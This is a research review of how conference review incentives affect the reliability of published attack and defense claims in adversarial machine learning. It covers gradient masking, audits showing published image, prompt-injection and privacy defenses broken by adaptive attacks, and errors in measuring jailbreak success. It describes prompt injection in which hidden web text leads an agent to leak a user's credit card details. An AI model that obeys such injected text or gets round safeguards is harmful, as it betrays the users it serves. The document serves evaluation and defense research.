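# How conference review incentives shape the evidence behind published AI attack and defense claims

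## Attack claims, defense claims and how conferences review them

Adversarial machine learning studies deliberate attempts to make AI systems fail and ways to prevent them. Attack papers present methods for making a system misbehave, and defense papers present methods for stopping attacks. Researchers publish most of this work at conferences, where a few reviewers judge each paper within weeks, the authors reply once or twice, and a senior reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection. Universities, companies and funders treat acceptance as a sign of quality when they award jobs and grants. Authors therefore have career and funding incentives to run some tests and skip others, and it is an open question how much those incentives weaken the evidence in published papers.

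### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, mentions an attacker who wants a self-driving car to misread a road sign. In research on images, the attacker usually changes a picture so little that a person would still give it the same label.

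Jailbreaks and prompt injections both target language models, but they differ in who the attacker is, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designers. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a letter making false accusations to somebody's employer, but write it when the user presents the same request as a scene in a novel.

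In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as instructions that an attacker places in outside content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. In OpenAI's example, a person asks an AI to research a vacation, and instructions hidden in a review on a web page lead the AI to recommend the wrong listing or give away the person's credit card details.

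### What the tests measure

No defense can stop an attacker with unlimited powers, who could rewrite the model. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, which states what attackers know, what they may change and what resources they may use. It should also define what counts as a successful attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight language models against an attacker who may send a single text prompt and read the response, but who cannot see the model's internal parameters or the operator's hidden instructions. A longer conversation falls outside that threat model. Nasr and colleagues allow their attackers far more, including large amounts of computing power and, in one setting, complete knowledge of the model. Carlini and colleagues likewise advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, an old rule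 of cryptography. They add that anyone trying to break a published defense must stay within the threat model its designers stated. An attack outside that threat model may be informative, but it does not refute the designers' claim.

For image classifiers the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter them within a stated limit. For *n* images *x*ᵢ with correct labels *y*ᵢ, a model *f*, and a limit ε on the distance *D* between the original and the altered image, it is

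$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x':\,D(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i]$$

The term in brackets equals 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because the formula takes the minimum, a single successful alteration makes the score for the whole image 0. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a common limit is 8/255, which means the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) scores models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) drew on 98 models listed there under this limit.

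Researchers cannot test every permitted alteration of a photograph, so they publish a model's accuracy under the attacks they tried. The model's true robust accuracy is the same or lower.

Work on language models more often reports the attack success rate, the share of attempted goals that the attack achieves according to a stated judging procedure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines this rate for an attacker who has up to *K* attempts at each goal and needs only one to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. With *p* at 1%, ninety attempts raise that chance to about 60%, although the attack itself is no better. Maple and colleagues count responses instead of goals, so their percentages measure something different.

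How the attacks were made matters as much as the score. In a static evaluation, researchers test a defense on a fixed set of attacks made without knowledge of that defense. The MLCommons benchmark is static and uses only known jailbreak techniques. This is suitable for comparing models, but it cannot show what an attacker who had studied one of them would achieve. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker begins once the defense is complete, and that if the designers then modify the defense, the new version needs a new adaptive attack.

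Gradient masking is a well-known problem that can make a vulnerable model look robust. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the model's gradient, a calculation of which small changes to the input would most increase the model's error. Some defenses distort that calculation, so the attacks fail even though harmful inputs still exist and a different method would find them. A static set of gradient-following attacks will then give the masked model the same good score as a robust one.

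### One success against every possible attack

Let *T* be the set of all attacks that a threat model permits. In their simplest forms, the two kinds of paper make these claims:

- Attack paper: there exists an attack in *T* that succeeds against the system.
- Defense paper: for every attack in *T*, the attack fails against the system.

One working attack is enough to prove an attack paper's claim that a system is vulnerable. It also refutes a defense paper's claim that the same system resists all attacks, which no number of failed attacks can prove. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) makes this point about computer security as a whole. Observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure, because a system without known flaws may have one that nobody has found yet.

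Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A test on a million random inputs would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. An attacker searches for the failure instead of waiting for it to occur by chance, so a failure rate that would be negligible for ordinary accidents may offer no protection against an attacker.

A defense paper makes a universal claim even when it reports a modest number. "60% robust accuracy" means that for 60% of the test images, no permitted alteration makes the model misclassify the image. Finding one such alteration for any of those images refutes the claim for that image.

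Attack papers rarely claim only that a weakness exists. They also report success rates and rank the new attack above earlier ones. A successful jailbreak demonstrates a vulnerability, as Nguyen and colleagues note, but does not establish how consistently the attack works across requests and models, or how much effort it takes. A finite sample can support a claim about rates if the choice of requests, the number of attempts and the judging are sound. An attack paper can therefore correctly identify a weakness but be badly wrong about its size.

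For some models, researchers can prove that no alteration to the input below a certain size changes the output. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where available, but in 2019 the guarantees covered only small alterations, and generally only a specific set of examples. Herley adds that every formal proof of security starts from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. Without a proof, the evidence for a defense is a record of failed attacks, and its strength depends on the attackers' effort and skill.

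### Breadth and reliability

The breadth of a paper's evidence is how many attacks, models, datasets and threat models its tests cover. The reliability of that evidence is how likely the paper's conclusion is to hold when other competent researchers test it again. Readers can see breadth by counting the rows of a table, but reliability is much harder to see, and a paper can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

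In an invented example, a classifier labels 100 test images correctly when nobody attacks it. Its designers add a defense that happens to mask the gradient, then run ten attacks that all follow the gradient and differ only in details such as the starting point. Each attack fools the classifier on 10 images, mostly the same ones, and together they fool it on 12. The designers report a robust accuracy of 88% and cite the ten attacks as evidence. Another researcher then writes an attack that doesn't use the gradient. It fools the classifier on 75 images, including the earlier 12, so robust accuracy is at most 25%.

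The ten attacks failed for the same reason, so the designers learned hardly more from running ten than from running one. Suppose each attack had a 50% chance of missing a real weakness. All ten would miss it about once in a thousand times if their chances were independent, but half the time if they all missed for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues point to two real attacks that overlap in this way, the Basic Iterative Method and Projected Gradient Descent, which are nearly identical apart from a random first step. Instead of both, they would rather see one of the two alongside a different type of attack.

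That kind of variety does make an evaluation somewhat more reliable. AutoAttack mixes attacks that use the model's internals with attacks that only query it. *RobustBench* also accepts outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, because designers could otherwise fit their defenses to the standard set. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring each image by the attack that does best on it. In the invented example, each of the ten attacks fails on 90% of the images, but this scoring gives 88%, the share on which all ten fail.

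Nasr and colleagues showed the gap between breadth and reliability in practice. They ran adaptive attacks on 12 recent defenses, whose original papers mostly reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

### From submission to decision

Whether a weak test gets published depends on what reviewers can check, and when. The 2026 cycle of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a convenient example because the conference publishes its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.

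Authors had to submit by September 24, 2025, and the main text could be up to nine pages. Appendices could be any length, but ICLR did not require reviewers to read them. It encouraged reviewers to look at code but did not require that either. A paper could therefore give the exact settings of an attack only in an appendix or in code, which reviewers did not have to check.

Reviewers wrote their reports between October 10 and 31. ICLR wanted four qualified reviewers and at least three high-quality reviews for each paper. Under its reviewer guide, reviewers had to consider, among other things, whether the paper supports its claims. They could request further experiments, but only limited ones that tested the existing results more thoroughly.

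The authors received the reviews on November 11 and had until December 3 for the rebuttal, their reply to the reviews. They could post comments, upload revised versions and use a tenth page for new results, and reviewers could change their scores in response. After that the reviewers went on in private with the area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. A more senior chair compared recommendations across papers, and the program chairs helped to settle the hardest cases. ICLR scheduled the decisions for January 22, 2026, four months after the deadline. (In this particular year a leak of reviewers' names led ICLR to reset all scores to their state before the rebuttal.)

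Other large conferences follow the same sequence, but their time limits and reviewer workloads differ. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave its 2026 reviewers four weeks to review about five or six papers each. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) gave authors five days in July 2026 to write their rebuttals.

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, or about four reviews per submission and slightly more than four per reviewer. Its 1,634 area chairs each oversaw about twelve submissions on average.

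The conference accepted 5,355 papers and gives its acceptance rate as 27.4%, which is 5,355 divided by all 19,525 submissions. The denominator includes 5,042 papers that their authors withdrew and 779 that the organizers rejected for breaking rules on procedure or content. Only 13,763 papers received an accept or reject decision, and among those the rate was 5,355 / 13,763, or 38.9%. (The published counts miss each other by 59 papers, too few to change either rate noticeably.)

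The higher figure overstates an author's chances at submission, because weaker papers are more likely to be withdrawn. According to Paper Copilot, a website that tallies review data, withdrawn papers had an average score of 3.36, compared with 3.96 for rejected papers and 5.39 for accepted ones. Many authors probably withdrew because they expected rejection. Any study that looks only at papers with a decision excludes this weaker quarter of submissions.

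### The argument in four premises

In a post about its rules for 2027, ICLR says that review should separate signal from noise and improve the quality of work, and that it also helps institutions to allocate jobs, tenure and grants. The same post concedes that checking whether convincing evidence accompanies a paper's main claims can take a huge amount of work. A critic of the system can turn those remarks into an argument with four premises:

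1. The evidence in published attack and defense papers is often weaker than the papers claim.
2. Reviewers often miss this.
3. Authors gain little from testing their own work harder.
4. Deadlines and rebuttals do not repair the problem.

The first premise would not be enough to blame conferences, because honest error and small budgets could produce weak papers under any system of review. Security tests are hard, and people fool themselves. Carlini and colleagues observe that attacks very often fail because someone made a correctable error in applying them. Nasr and colleagues note that automated attacks on language models are slow, expensive and often worse than skilled humans.

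The second and third premises concern incentives and support each other, because authors would have a strong reason to run better tests before submitting if reviewers reliably caught weak ones. The fourth addresses an obvious objection, that a reviewer can ask for the missing attack and the authors can run it during the discussion. Any of the four premises could be false even if the other three are true.

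To show that review incentives cause weak testing, researchers would have to compare similar papers reviewed under different rules and measure how reliable their conclusions are. The most convincing comparison would use random assignment: a conference could tell reviewers to require an adaptive attack for a randomly chosen half of its defense papers, and an independent team could later attack the defenses from both halves.

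Policy changes are the next best option. For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions, or one for newcomers whose papers have no qualified reviewer among their authors. Researchers could compare ICLR papers from before and after the change with papers from a conference without such limits, although AI writing tools are changing submissions everywhere at the same time. The 2026 score reset was also imposed from outside, but it affected every submission at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

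Most of the available data is observational. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) analyzes scores before and after the rebuttal in 2024 and 2025. If scores rise where authors added experiments, the experiments may have persuaded the reviewers, or researchers with stronger papers may have been better placed to run them. A score is also only a reviewer's opinion of the evidence. Audits, in which researchers test or reproduce published claims, come closer to measuring reliability, but an audit that breaks a defense does not show why its designers failed to break it first.

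## What happened when published defenses were tested again

Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly attacked other people's published defenses, and nearly all of those defenses did worse than their designers had reported. These audits are the main evidence for the first of the four premises, that papers often claim more than their tests support. Some audits are stronger evidence than others, because the auditors chose their targets in different ways and gave the attacker different powers, and because some defenses collapsed while others lost only a few percentage points.

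### Early audits of image defenses

Many early defenses tried to make classifiers label altered images correctly. Most failed, and some researchers turned to detecting altered images and rejecting them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors, from the first seven papers on the idea. They selected the papers by date, so they could not have chosen detectors because they looked weak. They considered three attackers for each detector: one who does not know it exists, one who knows what kind it is but not its internal parameters, and one who knows everything about it.

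Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their designers believed, even against the uninformed attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general-purpose attack. Against the fully informed attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector caught 98.5% of the uninformed attacker's images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The informed attacker evaded it every time, with changes to the digits only about 10% larger than those needed without the detector.

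On CIFAR-10, the same approach could catch 70% of altered photographs only by also flagging 40% of unaltered ones. Its designers had made no claim about CIFAR-10, so this result shows a limit of the method but does not refute any claim in their paper.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) retested nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR. These were all the accepted defenses whose designers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, except two that came with proofs. Seven of the nine owed their apparent robustness to gradient masking. The auditors broke six of those seven completely and one partly, staying within each paper's threat model. One design team had dismissed a stronger version of its own test as "computationally impossible", but the auditors found a practical way to run such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

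### How gradient masking works

A small invented example shows how a defense can stop an attack without making the model any more robust. A classifier gives an image one score for "cat" and one for "dog" and picks the label with the higher score. The image shows a cat. The attacker may change a single number δ, such as the brightness, by at most 0.3, and the lead of "cat" over "dog" is

$$m = 1 - 5\delta$$

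At δ = 0 the lead is 1 and the classifier is right. At δ = 0.3 the lead is −0.5 and it is wrong, so the image is not robust. An attack that follows the gradient discovers this as follows:

1. The model converts the lead into a probability for "cat", *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.73 at the start.
2. The attack measures the model's error as −log *p* and calculates how fast it grows with δ. The answer is 5(1 − *p*), or about 1.34.
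3. Because this number is positive, the attack raises δ by a fixed step of 0.1 and repeats the calculation. After three steps δ is 0.3 and the classifier answers "dog".

Suppose the designers multiply both scores by 200. This doesn't change which score is higher, so the classifier makes the same decisions, including the wrong one at δ = 0.3. But the lead at the start is now 200, and 1 − *p* is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Commonly used 32-bit numbers cannot represent anything so small, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so the attack has no direction to move in. It stays at δ = 0 however many steps the designers allow, and they record the image as robust. An attack that tries δ = 0.3 and checks the label succeeds immediately. The original attack also works again if an auditor divides the scores by 200.

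Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a real CIFAR-10 model. A gradient attack based on the usual measure of error lowered the model's accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while their full set of attacks lowered it to 40.2%. The model's designers had not been misled, since they had reported 43.2% accuracy under attack.

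The gradients of the ICLR 2018 defenses failed for other reasons. Some defenses included a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. Others changed each image at random, so a gradient calculated for one random change was wrong for the next. A third group chained so many calculations that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists warning signs that designers can check for. One is that an attacker who can see inside the model does worse than one who cannot. This should never happen, because the first attacker could ignore the extra information. One of the nine papers showed this sign in its own results. The designers' attack with full access reduced accuracy to 80%, but an attack without access, which used images made to fool a different model, reduced it to 67%. The auditors reduced it to 30%, lower than the same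 training method achieved without the proposed defense.

### The audits of 2020

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no manual tuning, and ran it with the same settings on more than 50 models from 35 papers. On all but one of the 49 models with no random component, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the models' designers had reported. For 13 of them, it was more than 10 points lower. Accuracy on one handwritten-digit model fell from 64.25% to zero.

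The median drop across all 49 models, calculated from the published figures, was about 4 points, and 36 models lost less than 10. Some of the small differences may have arisen only because some designers had used just part of the test set. Almost all the published results in this sample were therefore overstated, but only about a quarter were badly overstated.

AutoAttack does not adapt to the defense, so its results may still be too generous. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed a separate attack for each of thirteen defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Four of the thirteen also appear in Croce and Hein's audit. For one of these four, the designers had reported an accuracy of about 50%, AutoAttack brought it down to 18.5%, and the tailored attack to 0.16%. (The overlap also means that readers cannot add up the failures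 from different audits as if they were separate defenses.)

By then designers were trying to test properly. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. Carlini (2020) reports in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that only three of the thirteen papers did not include an adaptive attack. All thirteen defenses still failed, and most added no robustness.

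The auditors needed no new techniques to break these defenses. Designers had often reused an adaptive attack that worked against an earlier defense without considering what their own defense required. Carlini was most worried that the defenses still failed because they made the gradient hard to follow, as earlier ones had, even though the papers argued at length that they did not do this.

One of the thirteen papers reported nearly 40% accuracy against an attacker who may change each pixel by up to half of the full brightness range. This cannot be the true robust accuracy, because such an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform gray. The model must then give them all the same label, which is right for only about 10% of the pictures if there are ten equally common classes. The attack used to test the defense had therefore failed to find changes that would have lowered the model's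 accuracy further.

Later audits of other image defenses gave similar results. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested defenses that adjust themselves to each input while in use. None was significantly better than a model without this feature, and some were worse.

### Defenses for language models and private data

Nasr and colleagues extended this retesting to language models in an audit that appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They chose twelve defenses to cover a wide range of techniques and used the original designers' benchmarks, with some additions. For each defense, they picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks were automated searches that learned from failed attempts, and others came from an online competition with more than 500 participants. The table gives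 the results of the automated attacks.

| Type of defense | Defense | Attack success rate in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Additional instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% (as low as 1% with static attacks) |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% (2% with static attacks) |
| Filters that flag attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
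| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |
| | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |

The figure for Data Sentinel differs slightly from the others because it measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates are not comparable across defenses because the benchmarks differ. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so mistakes by an automatic judge do not explain the results. If anything, the rates are too low, because on a selected group of scenarios the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time.

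A second team, Jia and others, came to a similar conclusion about StruQ, one of the twelve defenses. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their audit, in which attacks on StruQ succeeded about 100% of the time on one benchmark and 80% to 100% on another. Their success rate against SecAlign, a related defense, was 88% on the first benchmark but only 46% on the second.

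Defenses that protect training data have the same problem. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* reported in 2024 that several of them leaked far more than their designers' tests had suggested, and that their ranking changed completely when they were retested. Many of the designers had tested with a weak attack or one not adapted to their defense.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, October 2026) found the same pattern in defenses against model inversion. In model inversion, an attacker with full access to a face recognition model tries to reconstruct recognizable faces of the people in its training data. Designers of recent defenses had often tested them with one fixed attack at its published settings, even when the defense interfered with the gradients the attack depended on. Smith et al. wrote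 that the field had "recreated a problem familiar from adversarial examples".

Smith and colleagues made simple changes to the attack's settings and tested it on nine defenses, several ordinary training methods and an undefended model. On one face dataset, measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. The largest increase was for the defense NegLS, where the attack could reconstruct the faces of 69.2% of people, up from 10.5%.

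Leakage from the undefended model also rose under the new settings, from 82.3% to 96.9%. NegLS therefore still gave some protection, but far less than it had appeared to give against the fixed attack. But on a second collection of faces, a model defended with MID leaked more than the undefended model, at 78.1% against 69.5%.

Measurement errors can also make a result misleading, and an audit that only made the attack stronger would miss them. Smith and colleagues also had a second model judge the same reconstructed faces, and the measured leakage for one target model rose from 43.0% to 90.1%. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a measurement problem with a guardrail, a filter placed around a language model. With the same attack, prompts and judge, the guardrail had a significant benefit in either three of four test settings or none, depending on which text the researchers let it read during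 scoring.

### How auditors chose their targets

None of these audits drew its defenses at random. Tramèr and colleagues considered only defenses accepted at three leading conferences and took one example of each idea. They published results for every defense they had selected, so they did not hide any that held up. But Carlini estimates that 50 to 100 defenses were submitted to each recent edition of those conferences, and he describes the thirteen they selected as ones that looked interesting. *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 test of whether AI agents can break defenses on their own, contains 46 defenses whose results its creators could reproduce, and it also favors variety.

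Auditing a variety of defenses can show that bad testing is not confined to one type, but it does not give a failure rate for the whole field. Suppose researchers had published 200 defenses, half of them weak, and auditors could spot the weak ones on a first reading. If the auditors picked thirteen weak ones, all thirteen would fail, even though the true failure rate was 50%. Audits that fail to break any defense are also probably harder to publish, though nobody has measured how many there are.

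Selection could also have had the opposite effect and made the field look better than it was. Croce and Hein could test a defense only if its designers shared the model or code, and several teams did not reply or had nothing to share. Designers who share working code may test more carefully than those who do not. It is not known which of these biases is larger.

The ICLR 2018 audit comes closest to a complete sample, because it covered every defense of a certain kind from one conference. Its result, seven of nine, is 78%, but nine papers from a single year are too few to support strong conclusions about other years. Even if the nine were a random sample from a larger field, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 94%. The 2017 audit covered all the early detectors, but it is even older. None of the studies described here is a comparably complete audit for language models.

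*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers tested their backdoor defenses in a much larger sample of 183 papers. A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training and later triggers with a particular pattern in the input. The sample includes every paper on backdoor defenses that the team found at nine leading AI and security conferences from 2018 to 2025, plus two influential papers from elsewhere. Researchers considered an adaptive attacker for about 58% of the defenses, or roughly 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. More than 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection of over a million photographs.

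These percentages measure breadth and are weak evidence of reliability. Nearly all the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also been published with an adaptive attack. Abad and colleagues reran about fifteen backdoor defenses, chosen partly because their code was available and easy to run. A few did well on MNIST or CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K only Metasift both stopped the backdoors and left the model accurate enough to be useful. The experiment used existing attacks, so a designer could have found these failures just by testing on a harder dataset.

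Audits of accepted papers also cannot show whether reviewers filter out the worst evidence, because they have no rejected papers for comparison. Croce and Hein's sample does include two models from papers that ICLR had rejected, but two cases are far too few for a conclusion. Those two models lost 32 and 23 points, while several models from accepted papers lost more than 30.

### Attack budgets and designers' replies

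Tramèr and colleagues, like the auditors of the ICLR 2018 defenses, kept to the threat model in each paper. Nasr and colleagues instead gave every attacker a large computing budget, which may be more than some designers had promised to withstand. They wanted to know whether a defense works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. They argue that a defense that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary processors does not protect the way encryption does. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* similarly argues that a model is not more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

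For a company that operates a chatbot, the cost of an attack and the attacker's persistence matter. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in a programming setting. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and a hundred would have been about 38% and 99%. A paper could have reported any of the three measured rates for the same model and defenses.

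This complicates the before-and-after comparison in the audit of language models. When Nasr and colleagues replaced a static test with a search, they changed both how well the attack fitted the defense and how much effort went into it. Some of the jump from 1% to 95% may therefore come from the extra effort rather than the better fit. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) sets a clearer limit on effort. Its adaptive attacker knows how the defense works but cannot see the model's parameters, and has at most ten rounds to improve an attack.

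*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that an attack can count as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favorable conditions, while a defense is expected to work for many models, datasets and attackers without making the system less useful. This is a reasonable objection to calling a defense worthless after one successful attack. It does not help designers who reported an attack success rate near zero and set no limit on the attacker's effort, because their claim covered the test that refuted it.

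Few designers seem to have disputed the results. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the designers of all thirteen defenses and offered to share code or altered images for checking the attacks. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one did not respond. After the ICLR 2018 audit, one team said it had not intended its method as a defense. The auditors also note, from correspondence with another team, that the team's defense might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how it processed the images. Although these replies are reported only in the auditors' own papers, twelve acknowledgments out of thirteen are good evidence that Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defenses correctly.

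### Defenses that held up

The best-known defense that held up when tested again is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. The ICLR 2018 auditors could not refute the claims for one such model, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two years later, AutoAttack lowered a reported figure of 47.04% to 44.04%. The original evidence was therefore quite reliable, although the defense was modest, since an attacker could still fool the model on more than half of the images. The model's designers had run all the checks for gradient masking that the auditors recommend.

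The other ICLR 2018 defense that held up had claimed only 16% accuracy, and the auditors measured 15%. They attribute the low claim to the designers' use of a strong attack in their own tests. This careful testing led the paper to report lower accuracy than the defenses that failed, and Carlini argues that authors have little incentive to accept a worse-looking result.

By 2020, the most robust CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's audit all used variations on adversarial training, and the best kept 59.5% accuracy under attack. Robustness to altered images remains a practical problem. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used basic techniques known for about a decade to attack six commercial models that process images and text. Across hundreds of attempts at two kinds of goal, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

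A proof limits how far a defense's result can fall when it is tested again. For one model in Croce and Hein's audit, the designers had proved that robust accuracy on handwritten digits was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value must lie within a range of less than one percentage point. In the 2024 audit, none of the privacy defenses could compete with a well-tuned version of DP-SGD, a training method that adds random noise and comes with a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

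Some newer defenses for AI agents enforce fixed rules about which actions the agent may take, whatever the model has read, rather than trying to recognize malicious text. Narisetty and colleagues tested one of these, Progent, on a small open model. Averaged over three runs, Progent reduced the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

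An attacker who knows the defense could still use the static attacks and get a 4.2% success rate, so the lower rate in the last figure suggests that the adaptive attack was weak or that the difference was due to chance. Narisetty and colleagues call the result a single small data point, from one attack template and a weak model, and leave stronger automated attacks to future work.

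## What happened when published attack results were measured again

Attack papers can also claim more than their tests support, especially about their success rates. When other researchers remeasured such rates, some barely changed and others fell close to zero.

A remeasured rate can differ from the published one for several reasons. If the original researchers measured badly, their number was misleading from the start. If they left details of the method out of the paper, the number may be correct even though nobody else can reproduce it. If the target model has changed since, a number that was correct may now be out of date.

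### The number of attempts

For *n* requests with up to *K* attempts at each, let *y*ᵢₜ be the model's response to request *q*ᵢ on attempt *t*, which a judge *J* marks 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate is then

$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for at least one } t\le K\big]$$

This formula can make a weak attack look strong, as in the earlier example from Nguyen and colleagues, where ninety attempts turned a 1% chance into about 60%. Real requests also differ in difficulty, so two attacks can have the same success rate on single attempts but very different rates over many attempts. In a hypothetical example, two attacks each succeed on 1% of single attempts, averaged over 100 requests. The first has a 1% chance on every request, while the second always succeeds on one request and never on the other 99. After ninety attempts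 at each request, the first attack's rate is about 60% and the second's is still 1%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The quantities behind the two rates must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must accurately measure its quantity (measurement validity).

One published comparison fails the first condition. The researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their new attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an older one, GCG. For each request, they collected 392 responses using the new attack and had a scoring model pick the most promising, but they collected only one response using GCG. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 of them would include at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year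 survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

The same paper had concluded that certain settings for how a model picks its words make it more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models and found that the success rate for single attempts stayed near 20% under almost all settings. Only the success rate for the best of 49 attempts rose, because more varied answers gave more requests a small chance of success instead of almost none.

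A fair comparison also gives plain requests, sent without a jailbreak, as many attempts as the jailbreaks get. One large study of 17 jailbreaks gave each jailbreak about fifty attempts per request, but plain requests only one. On one Llama 2 model, 31% of the plain requests succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request to the same model fifty times, with a setting that made its answers unusually varied, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the first study had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others less than 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but repetition alone may explain much of the jailbreaks' apparent success.

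The number of attempts can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on three small open models (Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3) with 50 harmful requests. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, while DeepInception, which places the request in a fictional scenario, succeeded 32% of the time. But the rewriting attack had five separate searches and up to 25 responses per request, and DeepInception had only one response. The researchers then allowed both attacks up to five responses, which cut the rewriting attack to one search. DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The change removed most of the rewriting attack's starting points as well as most of its attempts, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

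### What the judge counts as success

One paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic. It included the beginning of a response that seemed to contain dangerous instructions. In an early failed replication, Souly, Lu and colleagues (*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024) found that GPT-4's full responses were mostly incoherent or empty of useful information.

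The original paper covered twelve languages and considered an attacker who picks the best language for each request, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-4 between the two tests.

Souly and colleagues have stronger evidence about the judging. They had five people rate 1,361 responses for how far each jailbreak had succeeded, converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and compared them with the scores of automatic judges. The crudest judge, keyword matching, counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Its scores were 0.48 higher than people's on average, and it tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order (a rank correlation of −0.39).

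The team's own judge, StrongREJECT, uses a language model. It gives a refusal 0 and otherwise averages ratings of how specific and how convincing the response is. Its scores were 0.01 higher than human scores on average, and their rank correlation with human scores was 0.85.

Keyword matching overrates jailbreaks partly because a model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on a model that had no safety training to make it refuse. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to make this model's answers worse. The same jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions.

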